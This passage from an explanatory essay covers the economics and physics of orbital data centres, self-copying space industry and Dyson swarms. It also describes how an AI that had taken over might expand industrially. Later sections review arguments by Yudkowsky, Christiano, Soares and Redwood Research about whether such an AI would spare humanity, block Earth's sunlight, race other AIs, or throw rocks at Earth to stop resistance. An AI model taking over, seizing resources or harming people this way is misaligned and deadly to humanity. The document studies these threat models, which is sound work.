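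The table gives Forethought's cost estimates for a data centre that uses one gigawatt. Each includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment.

| Data centre | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, with its own solar panels and gas turbines | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit, launched at $250 a kilogram | $48.2 billion |
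| In orbit, launched at $100 a kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launched at $50 a kilogram | $30.3 billion |

SpaceX would have to fly each Starship about ten times to bring launch costs down to $100 a kilogram. Forethought expects orbit to hold little of the world's computing before 2030, assuming AI has not transformed the economy by then, but thinks it could take most new capacity later in the 2030s. Cooling accounts for only 2 to 5% of the cost.

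Failed chips are a bigger problem because nobody can replace them in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9% fail each year, so a satellite would lose about 38% of its computing power in five years. A commenter on *will we really put data centers in space*, an online discussion of the essay, thought this was optimistic, since chips might fail more often in orbit than on the ground. The commenter also objected to writing off the computers after five years in both places, since an operator on Earth could keep using old ones.

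Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is more sceptical. In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), he calculates that one megawatt of computing would need about 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. The complete spacecraft would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, orbit could match the cost of buildings and power on Earth only if building and launching the spacecraft cost a total of $250 to $1,000 a kilogram. The list price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that.

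Forethought's radiator figures imply a similar weight, about 35 to 44 kilograms per kilowatt, so the disagreement is mostly about how cheap launches and spacecraft will become. Musk's figure is only ten kilograms per kilowatt. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, uses it and finds that launching a gigawatt at $200 a kilogram would cost $2 billion, compared with $35 to 60 billion to build a comparable data centre on Earth. With Turyshev's weights, the launch would cost $7 to 12 billion.

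Van Berkel sees a different obstacle, the data traffic between chips during training. Running a finished AI model takes only a few racks of chips, which might eventually fit on one satellite. But training a leading model takes thousands of racks, which must combine their results after every step. On Earth, dense cabling carries this traffic. Van Berkel modelled 8,000 satellites flying in formation and linked by lasers like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and found that training would run 100 to 1,000 times slower. Lasers 100 times faster would help but still fall short of cables. He considers competitive training in orbit unlikely within ten years.

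An orbital data centre would also need a steady supply of new hardware. According to Universe Today's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, Turyshev estimates that keeping one gigawatt of computers up to date would take 12,000 tonnes of cargo a year, or about 2.3 Starship flights a week. Replacing the computers but reusing the solar panels would cut the cargo by 43%, but the cost of each calculation by only 10%, because new chips are expensive.

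Meeting the expected growth in American data centres with 100-kilowatt satellites would take at least 170,000 of them in five years. Universe Today's *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* puts the launches needed at about 33 Falcon 9 flights a week, with four satellites on each. The article seems to have divided by five years twice, and the correct figure is about 163 flights a week.

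These prices would matter less to an AI that controlled its own industry, but weight would matter just as much. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the rocket fuel for launching a satellite holds as much energy as its panels would deliver in five months. An industry powered by such satellites could not double faster than about every three and a half months, even if making them took no energy. If Binder's thin solar film survived in orbit and needed no frame, it would take only about a day and a half to deliver as much energy as its launch fuel holds.

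With film that light, an AI could keep its factories on Earth and put its power supply and computers in space, where their heat would not harm Earth. If it used the entire 1% heat limit for rocket launches, it could launch 3,700 tonnes a second. In a year, that would be enough film to generate more than twice the power that Earth absorbs from the Sun.

Launches from Earth would add the same amount of power every year, so matching the Sun's output would take more than a billion years. Even if the AI let Earth heat to 400 kelvin, it would take about two million years. To do it in decades, the AI would need factories in space that could build more factories, which none of the planned data centres would include.

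## Whether industry can copy itself away from Earth

A factory on the Moon or Mercury can copy itself only while it can get every part the copies need. It could make frames and pipes from local rock early on, but it might need chips, bearings and seals from Earth for much longer. An industry's closure is the share of its own mass that it can make from local materials. Many designs have less than 100% closure, at least at first.

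### Why the last few per cent matter

Suppose a lunar industry makes 96% of its mass from Moon rock and Earth has to send the other 4%. A 25-tonne excavator then contains one tonne of imported parts. If Earth sends 1,000 tonnes of those parts, the industry can grow to 25,000 tonnes and then has to stop, however much ore and sunlight remain. If c is the closure, E tonnes of shipments support at most M tonnes of industry:

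M = E / (1 − c)

Halving the imported share doubles the total mass that can be built per tonne sent. Raising closure from 98% to 99% therefore lifts the limit from 50 tonnes to 100, while raising it from 50% to 51% hardly changes it.

The last column of the table shows how long Earth would take to launch the imports for a complete sphere of absorbing statites at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The times are based on launching 3,700 tonnes a second, the most that rockets could put into low orbit within the 1% heat limit, and don't count the propellant needed to go beyond low orbit.

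| Closure | Most industry per tonne sent (tonnes) | Equivalent doublings | Time to launch the swarm's imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 82,000 years |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 | 27,000 years |
| 96% | 25 | 4.6 | 11,000 years |
| 99% | 100 | 6.6 | 2,700 years |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 | 270 years |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 13.3 | 27 years |

These times are overestimates if the collectors are plain sheets that need nothing from Earth, because then only the machinery uses imports. Shubov estimates that the machines that turn raw metal into finished parts together produce their own mass in 12 to 20 days. Over ten years, they would make roughly 180 to 300 times their own mass. With 96% closure for the machines and complete closure for the collectors, launching the imports would take 36 to 60 years instead of 11,000.

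Worn-out parts also need replacing. If Earth sent 1,000 tonnes a year and imported parts lasted ten years, an industry with 96% closure could never exceed 250,000 tonnes. Shipments that doubled as fast as the industry would avoid this limit, and an AI could manage this while its industry on Earth was still growing.

### Chips, bearings and plastics

Electronics account for about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of the 7.7-tonne starter set that Metzger and colleagues designed for the Moon. An industry that imported only its electronics could therefore grow to about 20 times the mass of its imports. Metzger and colleagues plan to make 90% of the electronics locally in the third generation of machines, 95% in the fourth and 99% in the fifth. If electronics stayed at 5% of the mass, the limit would rise to about 200, then 400, then 2,000 times.

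The planners consider nearly complete closure "vastly easier" than complete closure because chip-making equipment is heavy and would take up much of the industry's effort. An ASML extreme-ultraviolet machine weighs about 180 tonnes, more than NASA's whole lunar seed. Chips with coarser patterns need much simpler equipment, and the planners expect the first lunar chips to be coarse. A single laboratory could make them for the whole Moon.

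An AI could also fly chips in from Earth for a long time, because they weigh little. The bare silicon in an H100 weighs about 1.5 grams. If each tonne of machinery needed one such chip, a tonne of chips would supply about 680,000 tonnes of machinery. Once the AI wanted to spend the swarm's power on computation, it would need too many chips to fly in, and factories in space would have to make them. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so using a third of the Sun's output would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ kilograms of chips, or a tenth of the mass of the asteroid belt.

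The balls in a good bearing are round to within a fraction of a micrometre, and a crude 3D printer cannot come close to that. Simple tools can still make precise balls. Rubbing three metal plates against one another in turn makes all three flat, even if none was flat at first, and grinding balls between plates evens out their errors in a similar way. This is slow, but robots could do it. Magnetic bearings, which hold a shaft without touching it, would need no balls but would require electronics.

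Ordinary lubricating oil evaporates in a vacuum, and graphite is slippery only when there is some water vapour around. Spacecraft often use molybdenum disulphide instead, but molybdenum is rare on every candidate body. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, proposes using talc, which machines could make from common magnesium minerals, silica and water. Ellery is interested in what traces alien probes might have left on the Moon, so he works out what such a probe could make there.

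For plastics, Ellery prefers silicones, which contain about 32% carbon by mass, compared with 86% in polyethylene. They also withstand heat and radiation better. In his scheme, carbon monoxide and hydrogen react to form methanol, and hydrochloric acid turns the methanol into methyl chloride. The methyl chloride reacts with silicon, and adding water gives silicone and releases the acid for reuse.

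Each kilogram of silicone takes nearly a kilogram of acid through this cycle. If 1% of that acid leaked away, replacing it would use the chlorine in about half a tonne of lunar soil for every kilogram of silicone made. Recycling on the Moon would therefore have to be close to perfect, and so far the process exists only on paper.

### Elements in short supply

The table compares possible sources of four elements that are scarce on the Moon. The figures for polar ice and for Mercury's carbon come from studies that Shubov cites.

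| Element | Main uses | Moon | Mercury | Carbon-rich asteroids | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Plastics, steel | About 0.01% of soil, more in polar ice | 1 to 3% of soil, as graphite | 4 to 5% | Air is 95% carbon dioxide |
| Hydrogen | Plastics, water, refining | 48 to 73 million tonnes in polar ice | At least a billion tonnes in polar ice | About 1% | Widespread ice |
| Nitrogen | Chips, plastics, explosives | 0.01% of soil or less, some in polar ice | No known supply | About 0.2% | 3% of the thin air |
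| Chlorine | Refining, silicones | About 0.002% of soil | About 0.1% of soil | Up to 0.07% | About 0.5% of soil |

Metzger and colleagues think the Moon has every element a healthy industry needs, because spacecraft have found carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen in its polar ice. But the amounts would limit a very large industry. If silicones made up 1% of the machinery's mass, the accessible hydrogen would run out at 59 to 89 billion tonnes of machinery, even if none went into rocket propellant. NASA's lunar factories would weigh about 300 billion tonnes by the time they covered the Moon.

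Ellery concludes that the Moon needs asteroid material for complete closure, and suggests using mass drivers to help land asteroids there gently. Metallic asteroids would also supply nickel and cobalt. Carbon monoxide reacts with nickel at about 55°C to form a gas, which separates the nickel from the other metals. The gas then breaks down into pure nickel and carbon monoxide. The carbon monoxide is reused, so a small supply of carbon lasts.

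Ellery thinks asteroids alone would make a poor base, because their materials are spread among bodies on different orbits and are hard to handle in almost no gravity. Asteroids also have little of some useful metals. The Moon's richest deposits contain about 180 parts per million of neodymium, which is used in strong magnets for electric motors, while carbon-rich asteroids contain 0.4 to 8.

Mercury is better supplied than the Moon with everything in the table except nitrogen. If the graphite estimate is right, making a tonne of silicone would require the carbon in 11 to 32 tonnes of Mercury's soil, compared with about 3,200 tonnes of the Moon's. But steel and silicones would not make Mercury self-sufficient, and any missing element would have to be shipped a long way.

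### Machines that copy parts of themselves

No machine has yet copied itself from raw rock. The robots that come closest start with finished components. Around 2002, Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built robots that could assemble working copies of themselves. Freitas and Merkle quote the group's definition of self-replication as "assembling a functional robot from passive components". In 2005, a stack of four robotic cubes at Cornell University built another stack in about two and a half minutes, using cubes that people had left within its reach. These experiments show that machines can do the last step of copying, assembly, when someone else has made the parts.

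RepRap, a project that began at the University of Bath in 2005, designed a cheap 3D printer that could print about half of its own parts by number, not counting nuts and bolts. Hobbyists had built roughly 4,500 of them within two and a half years, but they still had to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic, and assemble the printers by hand.

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) applies the same approach to a small spacecraft. A robotic arm would scoop up metal dust from an asteroid, and a printer weighing about five kilograms would mix it with a binder and shape it into parts. The metal and the binder would come from different types of asteroid. The probe would make 47 kilograms of each copy and use 23 kilograms of parts brought from Earth, including computers, sensors, solar cells and wiring. That is about 67% closure, which Borgue and Hein round to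 70%.

Each copy would save only about two kilograms of launch mass, because a probe with no mining or printing equipment would weigh just 25 kilograms. Borgue and Hein calculate that their design would become cheaper to launch than ordinary probes after about 17 copies, or after seven copies at 75% closure, five at 80% and four at 90%. They judged complete self-copying infeasible with 2020 technology because AI, printing and mining were not advanced enough. A capable AI would remove the first of these obstacles, but it would still need a printer that could make solar cells and circuits, and in 2020 such printers weighed more than 100 kilograms each.

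Other designs plan for incomplete closure. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes sending parts for 3,000 robots, which would get the other 95 to 99% of their mass from an asteroid. The robots would then build simpler machines controlled by gears, levers and cams, much like those of the 18th and 19th centuries. These machines need no chips but are much harder to adapt to new jobs.

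### Tests with imitation Moon soil

Experiments on Earth have tested several steps in the chain. In 2020, researchers at the University of Glasgow removed 96% of the oxygen from simulated lunar soil by passing a current through it in molten salt at 950°C. This left a mixture of metal alloys that an industry could refine further. The salt was calcium chloride, which is 64% chlorine by mass. Chlorine is scarce on the Moon, so a lunar plant would have to bring its salt from Earth and lose very little of it. Ellery's lunar scheme relies on the same process for most of its metals, and his group has reported extracting aluminium from simulated soil of the Moon's highlands.

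In 2025, a team led by the University of Potsdam melted simulated lunar soil into glass and built perovskite solar cells on it. The cells converted about 10% of incoming light, and the researchers thought clearer glass could raise this to 23%. Because glass makes up nearly all of a panel's weight, they estimated that making it on the Moon would cut the mass to launch by 99.4%, so one tonne from Earth would replace about 170 tonnes of ordinary panels. The light-absorbing layer would still come from Earth. This weakens Shubov's worry that solar cells might be too difficult for a lunar base, since only the glass-making has to happen there at first.

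Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, announced in 2023 that it had made complete solar cells and electrical wire from simulated lunar soil, with silicon more than 99.999% pure. In 2025 it finished the detailed design of a system that it planned to run autonomously in simulated lunar conditions in 2026. These are the company's own claims, and independent researchers have not repeated the work.

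In 2024, astronauts on the International Space Station made steel parts with a European printer and wire brought from Earth. Planetary Resources, the former asteroid-mining company, printed an object from powdered meteorite in 2016, but did so on Earth. Each test used equipment that people had built, supplied and repaired on Earth, and neither linked digging, refining, shaping and assembly into one process. The closure of a whole industry could be much lower than the success of the separate steps suggests, because the industry would also have to make the refinery's pumps, heaters and valves.

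### The argument from living things

Biology shows that complete self-copying is possible. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has a genome that would fit in about 1.2 megabytes, and it can double every 20 minutes, but only in a broth of ready-made nutrients. The fastest photosynthetic microbes are a fairer comparison. They take about two hours to double using light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals.

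Microbes can copy themselves more easily than a factory can. Water brings them their ingredients already separated and dissolved, and they make only more microbes, which cannot smelt iron or run a mass driver. They would also grow poorly on the Moon. About half of a microbe's dry mass is carbon, so growing one dry tonne would take the carbon from about 5,000 tonnes of lunar soil.

Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" for their lunar industry, because no company or species copies itself without help from many others. They describe how microbes, fungi and lichens first turned Earth's bare rock into soil, which let plants and animals spread. A network of specialised sites, each making part of what the rest need, seems more natural to them than a single factory that makes everything.

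Earth's economy already makes nearly everything it needs to copy itself, so the dispute is about how small such an industry can be. NASA's team guessed 100 tonnes, while everything that people have built on Earth weighs about a trillion tonnes, most of it concrete and other building material. Ellery's factory module weighs 20 tonnes but needs two megawatts, about six times as much power per tonne as NASA's. Shubov thinks people may settle the solar system before anyone builds a fully self-copying factory.

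Shubov estimates that designing the equipment to shape metal and assemble machines could take hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work. An AI would have its greatest advantage over people in this design work. A million AI workers, each as productive as a human expert, would do 300,000 person-years of work in under four months. Testing would be harder to speed up, since a bearing that has to last five years may need to run for years to show that it does, and Shubov expects unforeseen problems.

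An AI could also make closure easier by sending a larger seed. A million-tonne seed could carry thousands of specialised machines that a 100-tonne seed would have to leave out, such as chip-making equipment.

### Molecular machines

A factory made of molecular machines could avoid many of these difficulties. The American engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea in the 1980s, proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules in the right position to bond. The same equipment could make computers, motors and copies of itself from a few simple chemicals, so an industry would not need a separate plant for each type of part. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram seed would make sense only with technology roughly like this.

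Small machines would also work faster for their size. If two robotic arms move at the same speed and one is a thousandth as long, the short arm finishes each movement in a thousandth of the time. Each arm's load is the same fraction of its own mass, so the short arm moves its own mass in material a thousand times faster. Drexler calculated that a kilogram of molecular machinery could make about a kilogram of products an hour.

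The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines could not work because their tools would be too bulky to control every atom in a reaction, and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells already build proteins by positioning molecules, and that his designs did not depend on the kind of tools Smalley described. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be.

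Chemists have made limited progress since then. In 2017, a team at the University of Manchester made a molecule that could assemble any of four versions of a chemical product on command. It worked in solution with ingredients that the chemists added, and could not build another molecule like itself. According to Epoch AI, few people have tried to work out how difficult molecular nanotechnology would be. An AI might solve the problem quickly, or find that cells are close to the best that chemistry allows.

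Molecular manufacturing would also change which bodies were attractive. Drexler's machines would consist largely of carbon arranged as in diamond, and the Moon has little carbon outside its polar ice. A tonne of machinery made entirely of carbon would need the carbon from about 10,000 tonnes of lunar soil, 33 to 100 tonnes of Mercury's soil if the graphite estimates are correct, or 20 to 25 tonnes of rock like that of Ryugu and Bennu.

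## What each order would mean for Earth

An AI could make Earth uninhabitable even if it mined Mercury or the asteroids first. People need farmland, a bearable climate and sunlight, and a large industry could take these away wherever it got its raw material. Dismantling Earth would take about 17,000 years with the surface at 2,000 kelvin, and nobody would survive the start of it.

### Earth first

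If the AI expanded on Earth first, people could lose their farmland before the climate changed much. Binder's thin solar film would deliver about 26 watts per square metre after losses. If the AI's industry ran on it, six doublings of humanity's energy use would take about 49 million square kilometres, roughly the area of all the world's farms and pastures. That much film would warm the planet by only about half a kelvin. Eight doublings would take more than all the land on Earth.

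An industry that ran on coal or fusion would need much less land but would release several times as much heat for the same electricity. It would warm Earth by about 2 kelvin after six doublings, 7 after eight and 14 after nine. These figures leave out the further warming from extra water vapour in the air. With either power source, people would have less than a decade if industry doubled every year, and about four months if it doubled every two weeks.

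None of this requires any of Earth's material to end up in a swarm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a more important and more plausible danger than a swarm around the Sun. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also predicts that, if the AI has no reason to keep people alive, industrial growth would kill everyone by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans.

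### The Moon or the asteroids first

Mining the Moon would leave Earth's land alone, apart from the factories and launch sites that built and launched the seed. A swarm of absorbing statites at Earth's distance from the Sun would use 0.3% of the Moon's mass, too little to change the tides noticeably.

But a hot Moon would radiate heat towards Earth. If the Moon's whole surface were at 1,000 kelvin, Earth would gain about 0.3 watts per square metre, around a tenth of what human-made greenhouse gases add now. At 2,000 kelvin, it would gain 4.6 watts per square metre, more than they add, and the Moon would look about a hundred times brighter than a full moon today. Launching the statites would take about nine years at the lower temperature and seven months at the higher one.

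Mining in the asteroid belt is too far away to affect Earth directly, so the effect depends on where the AI puts the collectors. A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block any of Earth's sunlight, but it would send heat back inwards. Wright points out that collectors that use their power on the spot, for example for computing, must eventually radiate all of it away. They cannot store much of it, because the sphere would soon become hot enough to break apart. Inside a complete sphere, Earth would receive infrared from every direction in addition to its normal sunlight.

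According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters found that a complete swarm of solar cells outside Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 kelvin. A simple calculation gives about the same figure for a black sphere at 1.2 times Earth's distance from the Sun. The table uses the formula that Balbi and Lingam apply to waste heat, with the sphere's infrared as the added heat.

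| Distance of complete sphere from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Temperature of the sphere | Infrared per m² of Earth's surface | Warming of Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 360 K | 945 W | 142 K |
| 2.13 (Peters's partial swarm) | 270 K | 300 W | 65 K |
| 2.77 (Ceres) | 237 K | 177 W | 43 K |
| 5.2 (Jupiter) | 173 K | 50 W | 14 K |

The formula may overstate the warming at ground level, because the air would absorb much of the infrared high up. Extra water vapour would tend to increase the warming there.

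A partial swarm would do far less damage. Peters's design, which covers only 22% of its sphere, would warm Earth by less than 3 kelvin. Most of the infrared would escape through the gaps, and a black layer on the outside of the panels would help them shed heat outwards. He told pv magazine that anyone planning such a project should first deal with its effects on Earth. He thinks even a partial swarm would need a system to control Earth's temperature. The magazine also reports that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life, but this is true only if the sphere is far from complete.

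Collectors in the belt would therefore delay harm to Earth the longest. If they caught a tenth of the Sun's light, nearly two trillion times the power humanity uses, they would warm Earth by less than 3 kelvin. But an AI that had only the belt's small mass would have a strong reason to send its collectors closer to the Sun, where a sphere of them would need far less material but would block Earth's light.

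### Mercury first

A swarm built from Mercury would probably stay near Mercury's orbit, between Earth and the Sun. A complete swarm would block all sunlight from reaching Earth. Soares writes that the biosphere would then freeze, but this depends on what the AI did with the energy. If the AI used it all within the swarm, the outer surface would radiate the Sun's full output at about 630 kelvin, and Earth would receive as much power as it does now, but as infrared instead of visible light.

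Earth would probably not freeze in that case. Its clouds and ice reflect nearly a third of sunlight but would absorb most of the infrared. Depending on how much infrared reached the ground, the average temperature could settle anywhere from about 10 kelvin below today's to 27 above. Plants cannot use infrared of this kind, so crops, forests and plankton would die at any of these temperatures, and so would nearly everything that eats them. If the AI sent much of the energy out of the solar system, for example to launch probes, Earth would get colder. With no heat arriving, the air over the continents would initially cool by about two kelvin a day.

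The damage could begin long before the swarm was complete. Collectors as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's could not easily leave the plane of Mercury's orbit, so the first stage would be a band catching about 5% of the Sun's light. That plane is tilted seven degrees from Earth's orbit, and Earth crosses it every May and November. Around each crossing, a solid band would hide the Sun for about 50 days. Infrared from the band would replace less than a tenth of the lost energy, so most land would freeze twice a year, including in the northern spring, when farmers plant many crops.

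How soon this would happen depends mostly on how heavy the collectors are. Under the assumptions of the 31-year plan, and ignoring Mercury's heat limit, the band would be complete about three years before the rest of the swarm. With Mercury at 2,000 kelvin and waste heat equal to the work of lifting, launching enough material for the band would take about 70 years. Thin collectors would be much faster to launch. A complete sphere of absorbing statites could be launched from Mercury in about two years at 1,000 kelvin, so starting there might delay the loss of sunlight by only a few years.

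### The price of a gap

The AI could leave a gap in the swarm for Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that it would not do so unless it cared about something on Earth. His comparison with Arnault's $77 shows only that a huge fortune gives its owner no reason to spend even a sum he could easily afford on a goal he doesn't have. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

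He also rejects the idea that people could trade for their sunlight. The law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In his example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trading saves one country an hour of work and the other five hours. But the law assumes that both countries' workers continue to exist. Once cars arrived, many horses were worth less than the hay they ate, and their owners sent them to slaughter. To trade for its sunlight, humanity would have to use it to make something that the AI valued more than anything the AI could make with the same light.

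Yudkowsky expects at least some AIs to want all the sunlight because companies train them to be persistent. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods and lived off a one-kilowatt solar panel, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. One commenter replied that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, often gave away points late in games it was sure to win, because its designers had trained it to win, regardless of the margin. This shows that a very capable system can take less than it could. The example is less reassuring for a goal such as acquiring energy, because there is always more to acquire.

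The gap would have to let through more than the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output that Earth receives, because the Sun is a disc, not a point. For people on Earth to see the whole disc through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide. About 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output would pass through, 30,000 times as much as Earth receives. On Arnault's scale, that loss is $2.3 million. Collectors farther out could reduce it by catching most of the light that missed Earth. The gap would also have to follow Earth around the Sun, perhaps with each collector turning edge-on as it crossed the line between the two.

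Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a gap in the swarm would not be enough to keep Earth habitable. Earth would get its normal sunlight plus about the same amount of power as infrared from the rest of the swarm, which would warm it by about 70 kelvin according to the waste-heat formula. The AI could block the infrared with a screen about 1.3 million kilometres wide, placed 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, with a hole in the middle for the Sun. At 10 grams per square metre, the screen would weigh about a fifth as much as the asteroid Ganymed. That is very little compared with the mass of a swarm, but the AI would have to deliberately design and maintain the screen.

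The best reply to Yudkowsky is that an AI would lose so little by sparing people that even slight concern for them could be reason enough. Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Keeping Earth livable might slow its growth by about a month, and the part of the universe it could reach shrinks only over billions of years. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting wildlife and on honouring gods that most of them don't believe in.

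Redwood Research also estimates a delay of less than a month, which would reduce the AI's eventual resources by less than a billionth. It expects that keeping people in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, and that scanning their brains and running them as software would take even fewer. An AI that cares only a little about people might therefore save them but still let the oceans boil.

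Soares answers that getting an AI to care even slightly about people, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it care properly. Another objection is that slight caring might not be enough to keep people alive. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that would pay one dollar for a person's survival in an economy that is taking Earth apart, where air, food and shelter would cost more than that. A participant in *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* replies that human kindness does not work like a budget, since even people who try to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

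Sparing people might delay AIs only slightly, but this protects people least when several AIs are racing each other. Christiano considers such a race the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A delay of a few days would matter little to the AIs as a group, but an AI that waited could lose most of what it hoped to win. Redwood Research adds that an impatient AI might also refuse to wait. It estimates that industrial expansion after a takeover would have about a 25% chance of killing a large share of people and a 15% chance of killing everyone, though it describes its notes as speculative and low-effort.

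Under the racing argument, an AI that could not risk losing a few days would have the strongest reason to use Earth's factories and fuel first.

### Earth as a workshop

Earth might also survive because its factories, ports and power lines would be more useful to the AI intact than as raw material. Everything people have built has about a six-billionth of Earth's mass, so scrapping it would yield almost no material. Once Mercury or the asteroids supplied most of the swarm's material, the AI might have little reason to dig up the ground beneath its own factories.

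This would protect the planet's crust better than it would protect people. Robot factories do not need crops or breathable air, and many could run at temperatures that would kill everyone outdoors. The protection would also weaken as the swarm grew. Ten doublings after industry in space matched the most that Earth could support, Earth's factories would make up about a thousandth of the total. Those doublings would take ten years at one a year, or about five months at one every two weeks.

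Machines that could take Mercury apart could do the same to Earth, although lifting a kilogram off Earth takes seven times as much energy as lifting one off Mercury. They would also make resistance difficult, since they could throw rocks at Earth from the Moon. A rock thrown this way would reach Earth at about 11 kilometres a second, with roughly 15 times the energy of its own weight in TNT, though small ones would burn up in the air.

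An AI that wanted heavy collectors might not leave Earth until last. At the same surface temperature, Earth could launch about as much material a year as Mercury, so once heat limited the digging on Mercury, mining both planets would nearly double the supply. An AI that wanted only a single layer of thin collectors would have no such reason to dig up Earth, but those collectors could still block Earth's sunlight.
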